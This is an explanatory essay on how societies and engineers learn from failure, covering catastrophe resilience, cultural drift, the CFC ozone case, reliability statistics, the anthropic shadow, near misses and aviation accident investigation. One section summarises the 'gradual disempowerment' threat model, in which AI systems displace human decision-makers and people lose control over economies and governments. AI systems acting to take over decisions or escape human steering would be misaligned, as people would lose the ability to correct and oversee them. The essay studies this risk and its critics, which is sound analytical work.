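When an outbreak begins in one city, doctors can study it while most of the world is still healthy, so trial and error can still help at the response stage, but an asteroid strike offers no similar chance to learn.

Resilience also varies by place. *No Place to Hide?* compares how well different places could withstand nuclear war, asteroids, volcanic eruptions, pandemics and several other global catastrophes, and finds none resilient to all of them. Australia does best across the widest range, but even it would need trade and international cooperation. Humanity is still much more likely to survive a catastrophe than to avoid all damage from it. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that natural threats are extremely unlikely to cause extinction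 and that the risk from human-made ones is far more uncertain.

One event can also weaken several layers at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a regional war, which might not threaten extinction itself but could make countries less willing to cooperate against other dangers. If a war doubled *c*, *g* and *e* in the example above, *p* would rise eightfold, to 0.8%.

### Too few cultures to choose among

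A civilization might also decline without any single disaster. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that this may already be happening, because too few separate cultures remain for elimination to correct their mistakes.

In Hanson's account, there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures three hundred years ago, and war, famine and disease tested them often. When one developed harmful habits, its neighbors quickly replaced it. Nations later absorbed these cultures, and a single elite culture now dominates the world. Cultures now rarely die, yet their norms change faster than before, often because activists push for changes that have little to do with survival. Hanson calls this cultural drift. He exempts technology and business methods, which individual firms can vary. He worries about norms that people find hard to change alone, especially those that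 affect how many children they have.

Selection has little effect on a disadvantage smaller than one divided by the population size, according to a rule of thumb for genetic drift. If the same rule applied to cultures, selection among 200,000 of them could act on a norm that lowered a culture's chance of survival by 0.001% per generation. Among 200 national cultures, selection would have little effect on any disadvantage below 0.5%, and with one culture it could not act at all. The comparison is loose, because cultures copy from one another in ways that genes do not.

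Hanson's clearest evidence is the fall in birth rates. He projects that the world's population and economy will peak and then shrink, that innovation will stop, and that insular religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling every twenty years, will dominate the world within a few centuries. At that rate, today's roughly 400,000 Amish would number 13 billion in 300 years. If they doubled every forty years instead, they would number only about 72 million, so the forecast depends on the current growth rate lasting for centuries.

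*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay written after an interview with Hanson, treats the prediction about innovation as his weakest. The prediction relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer new ideas. Charles Jones, whose model Hanson cites, wrote that his results were "not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, leading scholars of cultural evolution, think that universities and research institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably does not know the relevant economics. He grants that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but he doubted that it would arrive in the 50 to 100 years he thought were left. Recent progress in AI has made that doubt hard to defend.

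Another critic, in *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, points out that if the Amish replaced today's liberal societies, elimination would be working as it should. Hanson answered that people value things in their present culture that its successors would not keep, and that the fall of such a global culture would cause widespread destruction. The fear is reasonable, but it rests on what people value. Hanson calls a culture maladaptive if it leaves too few successors, which does not show that its norms are bad for the people who live by them. Elimination was also brutal in the past. Hanson lists a revival of poverty, war and disease among the possible remedies, though he acknowledges the severe harm they would do. His claim that elimination now corrects shared norms only slowly is more convincing than his forecast of decline.

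### Harms that everyone shares

People are more likely to miss a slow harm when it affects everyone, because they have no unaffected group for comparison. Robert Kehoe, a scientist whose work the lead industry funded, found lead even in villagers in rural Mexico and argued that the levels common in healthy people were natural. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that typical Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount. He calculated the natural amount from how much lead people would absorb without mines, smelters and leaded gasoline, since it could not be measured in any living population.

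Some failures could be slower still. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a society that settles into a structure unable to adapt to new circumstances, and suggest that it might take hundreds or thousands of years to go extinct. Bostrom calls a future in which an advanced civilization gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value a "whimper". Each generation during such a decline might think its own conditions were normal.

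Scientists caught one global harm before it became obvious. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans because they were stable and not very toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and harms crops.

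Elimination could not have corrected the error of using CFCs, because the chemicals spread around the whole planet. A country that gave them up was no better protected than a neighbor that kept using them. Comparing the two countries would not have shown the harm, and the one still using CFCs would have had cheaper refrigerators.

The prediction was right about the cause but missed where the damage would be worst. Models of the time suggested a gradual ozone loss of several percent. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third in about a decade. The models had left out reactions on the icy clouds that form over Antarctica in winter. Without decades of routine measurements, nobody would have known the normal ozone level there.

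In 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol, and later tightened the limits to a near-total ban. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so ozone recovers slowly. According to a 2022 international scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. NASA scientists have estimated that if CFC use had kept growing, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. The remedy was unusually manageable because only a few companies made most CFCs and they could develop substitutes.

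### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible slow failure that would be much harder to measure. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over their own societies as AI systems take over more work and decisions, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

Economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people to function. About 60% of American GDP pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems could do all this work more cheaply, economies and governments would depend less on people. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

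Competition would speed up the change. Suppose firms where people check the important decisions start with 90% of an economy's output and grow by 2% a year, while the remaining firms leave those decisions to AI and grow by 10%. After about 29 years, each group produces half the output. The economy has more than tripled and no firm has had to fail, so nothing in the usual statistics looks wrong. Countries would face similar pressure from rivals that gave AI more control over defense and administration.

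Elimination also used to limit the harm institutions could do. An ideology that ruined its followers eventually ran out of them, and a government that treated its people badly enough risked losing its army. If AI systems could replace the followers and soldiers, these institutions could keep harming people without failing. People might stay rich but have little say in decisions or, worse, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

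Some remedies could move the problem elsewhere. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They acknowledge that there is often no outside standard for judging how well an economy or a state serves people, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

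Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes feedback that makes matters worse but not feedback that could slow or stop the decline. In his view, it describes a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which would be unusual in history. People act on their expectations, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. If enough people expected AI to take away their livelihoods or their say in politics, they might organize against it well before it could. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity, and thinks the most consequential disruptions may come from people's expectations of advanced AI as well as from the technology itself.

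Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect it to weaken. Strikes are less effective when employers have an alternative to human workers, and AI surveillance could help a state stop protests before they grow. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people would act while employers and governments still needed them. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict but does not estimate how strong it would be or who would win. The Montreal Protocol is some evidence for his view, since governments acted together against a harm that most people had not yet felt. But the treaty bound competitors to give up CFCs together, and substitutes kept the cost low, whereas a firm or country that held back on AI by itself could lose ground to every rival that did not.

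## What a record without disasters can prove

A clean record is evidence of safety, but when failures are rare it is weaker evidence than it looks. People who run chemical plants often conclude from years without an accident that the danger is small. The danger to global civilization can seem small for the same reason, since no global civilization has failed so far.

### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails with probability *r* on each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − *r* and through *n* trials with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a long clean record unlikely, so a long clean record counts against high rates. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

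(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *r* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The approximation is poor when there are few trials, so this table uses the exact equation.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
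|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

A single success rules out only failure rates above 95%. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure.

The 5% is a convention. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a way to estimate how many database records match a query, uses 10%, which gives a bound of about 2.3/*n*. An observed rate of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the example of an event with a probability of 1 in 200, which has a 0.67% chance of never happening in 1,000 trials.

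Such luck matters more when a buyer picks a machine because of its clean record. Suppose the buyer tests 100 models of pump 100 times each, and every model has a 4% failure rate. One or two models will probably pass without a failure, and the rule of three will wrongly put their failure rates below 3%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops bounds for situations like this, in which engineers monitor many components or possible failures at once.

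The rule also assumes that future use will resemble the trials. If 1% of future cases are of a kind that never occurred in the trials, the machine might fail in all of them. Its failure rate could then be 1%, ten thousand times the bound given by three million clean trials. Similarly, a thousand dams that come through the same dry decade have not been tested against a flood. An adversary may also change the conditions on purpose, for example by attacking long-used elliptic curves with new mathematics.

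### One failure in a billion

Designers of life-critical software, such as aircraft controls, may have to keep the chance of failure on a ten-hour mission to one in a billion. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), calculates how long it would take to test this. A program that just meets the requirement fails once in ten billion hours on average, so testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. By the rule of three, establishing the rate from a failure-free record would take three times as long.

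Programmers can fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate, but this does not save enough time. In data that Butler and Finelli took from an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

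Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that the majority of versions produce. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, the chance of failure in any hour could be as high as 1%.

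Testing cannot settle whether such rare failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures happen once in ten million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. If they took this as proof of independence, their estimate of the system's failure rate would be more than 300 times too low. John Knight and Nancy Leveson were able to test independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

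This conclusion does not apply to all software. If a program handles only one input a day and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, testing it to the same requirement would take about 1.3 years by Butler and Finelli's formula. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. But a flight control system handles about ten inputs a second, and engineers cannot slow it down to make testing easier.

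### What earlier evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning, which combines what people had reason to believe before a test with the result of the test. Suppose engineers start out with no idea of a program's failure rate and treat all rates as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance that the program will run for another *s* hours is

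*t* / (*t* + *s*)

The program therefore has a 50% chance of doubling its running time without a failure. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour mission, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of running for another billion hours.

Engineers can conclude more from the same test if they know more beforehand. Suppose they know that a design is either sound, with a failure rate of one in ten million, or flawed, with a failure rate of one in a thousand. A sound design will almost certainly pass 3,000 trials, while a flawed one has a 5% chance of passing.

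| Chance that the design is sound, before testing | After 3,000 clean trials | Average failure rate after testing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.3% | 1 in 21,000 |
| 90% | 99.5% | 1 in 180,000 |
| 99% | 99.95% | 1 in 1.7 million |

In the last row, 3,000 trials support a failure rate that would take about five million trials to establish by testing alone. The result is a guess if the 99% was only a guess, because the rest of the support comes from whatever justified that figure, such as a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification or the records of many similar programs.

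The example also leaves out rarer flaws. A design that fails once in a million trials would pass the test 99.7% of the time, so passing would hardly distinguish it from a sound one. Almost all confidence that a design has no flaw that rare must come from the earlier evidence. Butler and Finelli likewise thought that for the most reliable systems, engineers would have to choose a design method by extrapolation or by reasoning that no experiment could check.

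### The anthropic shadow

A civilization's own record can't include a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate such risks from their own past will therefore underestimate them.

Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption during some period, and a planet's inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have no eruption, and the inhabitants survive on about 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, only 50, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high.

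If *P* is the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* is the chance that observers survive it, the ratio of the true chance to the share of survivors with a catastrophe in their past is

*η* = (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

With *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, *η* is 0.55/0.1 = 5.5. As *Q* approaches zero, *η* grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no reason for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

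Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders could not destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon with higher energies for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody could have observed any other outcome. They are less concerned about risks that scientists can estimate from evidence beyond the Earth, such as a collision with a passing star.

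Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had different evidence. Survival is evidence that the risk is low. For example, suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which their ancestors had a 10% chance of surviving. They compare the observed rate of one eruption in 11 periods with a risk of one in two per period, the estimate they would get by multiplying the observed rate by 5.5.

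| What happened | Chance if the risk is 1 in 2 | Chance if the risk is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| There was one eruption, given that people survived | 39% | 10% |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

Someone who looks only at the middle row will favor the higher risk by about four to one, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But survival favors the lower risk by about 280 to one. Together, the two favor the lower risk by about 72 to one, exactly as the evidence would if eruptions were harmless. The 10% chance of surviving the eruption multiplies both figures in the bottom row, so it cancels.

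Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a planet with no eruptions. Unlike people on Earth, she could have found that everyone on Earth had died. But if they all know the same facts about the Earth's past, Thomas sees no reason for her to estimate the risk differently than they do.

Thomas's argument is convincing for this kind of case. The factor of 5.5 is a correct answer to a different question, namely how few eruptions survivors should expect to find if they already know the true risk. He expects some people to dispute his assumption that ordinary reasoning about chances can ignore how many observers there are. Philosophers have competing theories about that, but Jessica Taylor's essay *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* shows that the two main ones agree in a simple case. She supposes that the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing human extinction,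 with both equally plausible beforehand. Under either theory, survivors should favor the lower risk by 90 to one.

Survival may still be weak evidence. If Taylor's alternatives were 50% and 10%, surviving would favor the lower risk by less than two to one. The length of the record matters too. Humans have existed for roughly 200,000 years, so by the rule of three, the risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below about 1 in 67,000 per year. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If the annual risk had been constant, that period without a civilization-ending war would rule out only risks above about 3.6% per year.

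### Near misses

Near misses happen more often than accidents, so they can reveal a danger much sooner. Suppose a chemical plant has made 10,000 batches without an explosion, but ten batches overheated and an operator noticed in time. The lack of explosions shows only that they probably happen less than once in 3,300 batches. If engineers know that operators overlook one overheating batch in 100, they can estimate the rate at one explosion in 100,000 batches. This estimate depends on the accuracy of that figure and leaves out explosions with other causes.

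Near misses can also reveal causes, which is one reason airlines collect reports of them. *Correlation Between Self‐Efficacy and Problem‐Solving Behavioral Intentions Regarding Near Misses* describes a nursing student who picked up the wrong intravenous bag because somebody had stored it in the wrong place. Somebody caught the mistake before it harmed the patient, and the hospital could correct the storage error. The article also cites a study of 1,173 nursing students in China, in which near misses made up 87% of the adverse events they reported.

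Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, found that managers tend to count near misses as successes rather than warnings, and feel safer afterward. In one experiment, people judged the manager of a spacecraft project that had escaped failure by luck about as favorably as the manager of a successful one.

In another study, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on when a dust storm threatened. All of them saw the same figures for the risk of damage, but only some read that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. That group was more willing to drive. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and attribute this willingness to a lower feeling of risk.

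If participants trusted the figures, past luck should not have changed their decision. If they did not, a few safe drives could justify only a little extra confidence. Three safe drives, for example, rule out only damage rates above 63%.

A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines near misses as events that had a real chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, did not. It found that people took more risks when they saw such an event as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. A family whose house survives a hurricane might decide that the house is sturdy, or might notice that a tree fell just short of the bedroom. When a nuclear bomb accidentally falls from an aircraft and does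 not explode, engineers can take this as proof that its safety devices work, or they can check how many of the devices failed.

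## Aviation: safety learned from accidents

If an engineer had found the hidden fault in the first workshop boiler to explode, the owners of the other 99 faulty boilers could have replaced them. Commercial aviation corrects many of its errors this way. Investigators work out why one aircraft crashed, and regulators order changes to every aircraft of the same type.

Elimination would work badly on airliners because it needs units that differ. Aircraft of one type are built from the same drawings, so a design fault in one is in all of them, and the ones still flying are no better designed than the one that crashed. But this uniformity helps investigators, because a design fault they find in one wreck will be in the rest of the fleet.

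### From wreckage to a binding order

Investigators start with the wreckage and two crash-resistant recorders. One stores measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions, and the other stores cockpit sound. The Australian chemist David Warren proposed recording cockpit sound in the 1950s, after helping to investigate the crashes of the Comet, an early jet airliner that carried no recorder.

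Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, sets the rules for accident investigations. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation, and the countries where it was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can take part. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that an investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Witnesses may say less if they fear punishment. Investigators should also be independent of the aviation regulator, since its own mistakes may have contributed to the crash.

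A preliminary report is due within 30 days of the accident, and a final report within a year if possible. In the final report, investigators give the causes and recommend changes, but their recommendations are not binding. The regulator decides whether to issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or alter every affected aircraft. Other countries usually adopt the directives of the country where the aircraft was designed. Investigators also send a coded summary to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. The summary includes the aircraft model, the phase of flight and the type of accident, according to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*.

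In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage in flight. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that American investigators blamed the airline's maintenance program for missing extensive fatigue damage (cracks that grow under repeated loads). Their recommendations began a long effort against such damage. The regulator has issued about 100 directives on it, but a general rule did not follow until 2010.

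Many investigations never produce a recommendation. *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes industry groups' concern that delays in investigations limit chances to improve safety. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) reports the same complaint about national agencies around the world. As a partial remedy, Annex 13 lets a country that took part in an overdue investigation ask to publish its own statement of the safety issues. If the country gets no reply within 30 days, it should publish the statement.

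### The Comet

In May 1952, the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It cruised at 35,000 feet or more, about twice as high as other airliners, and the air pressure in its cabin was 8.25 pounds per square inch higher than outside. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), de Havilland tested sections of the cabin to twice that pressure difference, although British rules required only one and a third times the difference. The company and its regulator believed a cabin that survived this test would not fail from fatigue in service.

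In May 1953 a Comet broke up in a violent storm near Calcutta, killing 43 people, and an Indian inquiry blamed the storm. That summer, de Havilland tested the cabin for fatigue by repeatedly pressurizing a section of it. The section lasted 18,000 cycles before the metal failed at the corner of a window. The company had planned for each Comet to make 10,000 flights, so the result seemed reassuring.

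On January 10, 1954, another Comet broke up in good weather near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet flights. A committee of engineers considered engine fire, gusts, faulty controls, fatigue in the wings and several other causes, and had the aircraft modified to guard against each. They thought fire most likely, and did not suspect fatigue in the cabin because it had withstood 18,000 cycles in testing. The minister let flights resume on March 23, when the navy had recovered only part of the wreck. Sixteen days later a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

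This time the government withdrew the Comet's permission to fly. Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, had a complete Comet cabin put in a tank of water, and his staff pumped more water into and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of a flight. They used water because a cabin filled with compressed air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb when it burst, destroying the evidence. This Comet had made 1,230 real flights, and its cabin failed after another 1,830 simulated ones, when a crack spread from the corner of a window.

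The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft 900. Both numbers were consistent with the tank test, because fatigue life can differ by a factor of nine between structures built to the same drawings. Researchers also dropped wooden models to see how the pieces of a Comet would fall, and the navy used the results to decide where to search. Within hours, the navy recovered a piece of the cabin roof with clear signs of fatigue.

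*De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, by the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains why the earlier fatigue test was so misleading. De Havilland ran it on a section of cabin that it had already tested to twice the working pressure, which was more than required. Those overloads had permanently changed the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. The Comets that carried passengers had never undergone such overloads, and their cabins could fail after only about 1,000 flights.

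From 1956, British rules required fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. De Havilland also replaced the Comet's squarish windows with oval ones. But by the time the much-improved Comet 4 appeared, the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8 dominated the market, according to the Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*. *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation* credits Boeing and Douglas with learning from the Comet and adding fail-safe features, such as extra structure to carry the load if one part breaks. The Comet was eliminated from the market, but its rivals could avoid its flaw without first losing aircraft to it.

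Their solution later needed correcting too. In 1977 a 707 flown by the British airline Dan-Air lost part of its tail to fatigue, and slides by the FAA (2011) list the accident among the failures of "fail-safe" airplanes that reinforced doubts about the approach. Designers now assume that cracks will appear, and they calculate how often mechanics must inspect the structure to find them in time.

### The 737 MAX

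The Comet went back into service before anyone knew why it had crashed. Investigators identified the main problem with the Boeing 737 MAX within weeks of its first crash, but regulators let the aircraft keep flying.

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Its data recorder showed that a faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high. A program called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, then repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. MCAS had also pushed the nose down on the aircraft's previous flight, and that crew had recovered with the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. But their written report omitted important symptoms, and mechanics cleared the aircraft to fly again.

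Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to respond to such a failure. In December its own analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it was not corrected. The agency still expected that pilots could cope until Boeing changed the software, because they had been warned. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the motor that MCAS used, as instructed, but at high speed they could not move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

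The MAX had been in service for 17 months when the Lion Air aircraft crashed. If the fault caused a crash every 17 months on average, a six-month wait for new software would carry about a 30% chance of another. This estimate is crude, because one crash is very little evidence about a rate. It also ignores a warning, which should have lowered the risk, and the growth of the fleet, which would have raised it. The decision to keep the MAX flying assumed, as the original design had, that pilots would respond correctly within seconds.

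Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, and U.S. airlines could not fly it again for 20 months. In the new software, MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time they indicate a problem, and cannot overpower the pilots. Boeing made this change on every MAX, including those whose sensors had never failed.

### How much safer flying has become

Arnold Barnett of MIT and his colleague Jan Reig Torra calculated how many times passengers boarded an airliner for each passenger killed.

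| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39. Accidents of all kinds became rarer too. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reports that American Airlines' accident rate fell from 24.8 per million departures in the late 1950s to 3.8 in the early 1980s, and Delta's fell from 10.9 to 1.6. Investigations account for only part of the decline, because engines, weather forecasts and flight simulators also improved.

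IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. The ten-year average is 1.31, so the rate is no longer falling quickly. Eight of the accidents were fatal, compared with an average of six a year over the last five years. The difference could easily be chance, since an average of six would produce eight or more in about one year in four. Deaths on board rose from 244 to 394. IATA's director general, quoted in Connecting Travel, put the risk of a fatal accident between 2021 and 2025 at one in 5.6 million flights.

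Two crashes caused about three-quarters of the deaths on board in 2025. In January an Army helicopter collided with an airliner approaching Washington, killing 67 people, 64 of them on the airliner. In June an Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after takeoff from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 on board and 19 people on the ground. The preliminary report said that both engines' fuel switches had moved to "cutoff" seconds after takeoff, but did not explain why. A year later, *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the engine analysis was still unfinished.

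Investigators finished several other cases in 2026, and most had more than one cause. Savarese's *Brazil probe shows severe icing contributed to 2024 plane crash* (2026) reports that ice, mechanical failures and distracted pilots all contributed to a crash that killed 62 people near São Paulo. The investigators' report took almost two years. ABC News' *Probe cites history of overweight flights, inadequate oversight in deadly crash* (2026) covers a commuter flight that crashed off Alaska in 2025, killing ten. Firehouse's *Human Error, Oversight Failures Factors in Deadly PA Medical Jet Crash* (2026) lists tired pilots and a wrong tail setting among the findings on a 2025 crash in Philadelphia.

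### Do airlines learn from their own failures?

Haunschild and Sullivan tested whether airlines learn more when their failures have varied causes. They studied 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. Two people read the official reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories. If *P*ᵢ is the share of causes in category *i*, the variety of causes is

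*H* = −Σ *P*ᵢ ln *P*ᵢ

An airline whose failures all had the same cause scores 0, and one with four equally common causes scores 1.39. The study combined scores from the previous three years, giving recent years more weight.

Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had fewer of them. Airlines one standard deviation higher in variety had 1.66 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about four. Repeated failures of one type made that type rarer only when each failure had a single cause.

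Haunschild and Sullivan think varied failures make managers look beyond the person who made the last mistake. An airline executive told them about two accidents that happened within a year. In one, a pilot took off without removing ice. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline realized that its emphasis on leaving on time had encouraged both.

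The largest airlines did not improve more when their own failures were more varied. Airlines with many types of aircraft improved as the industry gained experience, which may mean they learn from other airlines' accidents. But the study measured industry experience by total miles flown, which rises every year, so the improvement could also reflect better technology and stricter rules. The variety of past failures is also hard to separate from their number, since airlines with more failures usually had more kinds of them.

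Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, also examined near misses, using data from 1990 to 2007. The sample was 64 American airlines, according to *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016). They compared each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between airlines did not affect the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

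Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that airlines learned from a near miss when it belonged to a category already known to cause accidents. It describes a Southwest Airlines flight that ran off the end of a short runway in Burbank, California, in 2000 and stopped near a gas station. The pilots had used a steep, fast approach that seemed normal because it had worked before. Lucky escapes often have this effect.

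The Washington collision is a more recent example. The FAA had data showing that, in a little over three years before the collision, helicopters and airliners near the airport had passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other more than 15,000 times. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route too close to the path of landing aircraft and for failing to act on the data.

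### Reporting mistakes in confidence

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood their instructions for landing near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The American government then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to the space agency NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes warnings. The FAA usually does not penalize people for unintentional violations they report within ten days, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. Other industries have copied the system, and proposals for reporting AI incidents use it as a model.

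Airlines also collect reports from their own staff. Risk & Regulation's *The invisible work of risk management* describes flight safety investigators who spend much of their time assessing minor incidents and seldom visit crash sites. The number of reports is a poor measure of danger, because it depends on what happens to the people who send them. The Cato Institute notes that reports of near misses in the United States fell to 231 in 1972, when a promise of immunity expired, though nothing suggests that flying became safer that year.

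### What aviation has that other fields may lack

Airlines make nearly 40 million broadly similar flights a year, so even rare faults show up, and a correction from one flight applies to many others. The damage from any one accident is also limited. The deadliest aviation accident, a collision between two Boeing 747s on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, but the rest of the industry could study it and keep operating.

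Investigators usually have evidence to examine, but when Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in 2014 with 239 people on board, they had neither the main wreckage nor the recorders. They could not determine why the aircraft disappeared, so regulators could not issue a directive to correct the cause.

Regulators can also ground a whole fleet while the cause of a crash is still uncertain. In November 2025 an engine tore off a UPS MD-11 cargo jet during takeoff from Louisville, and the crash killed the three crew members and people on the ground. The FAA grounded all MD-11s four days later. The NTSB found fatigue cracks in the engine's mounting. Boeing had told operators in 2011 that a bearing in the same type of mounting had failed on three other aircraft, but said this would not make flying unsafe.

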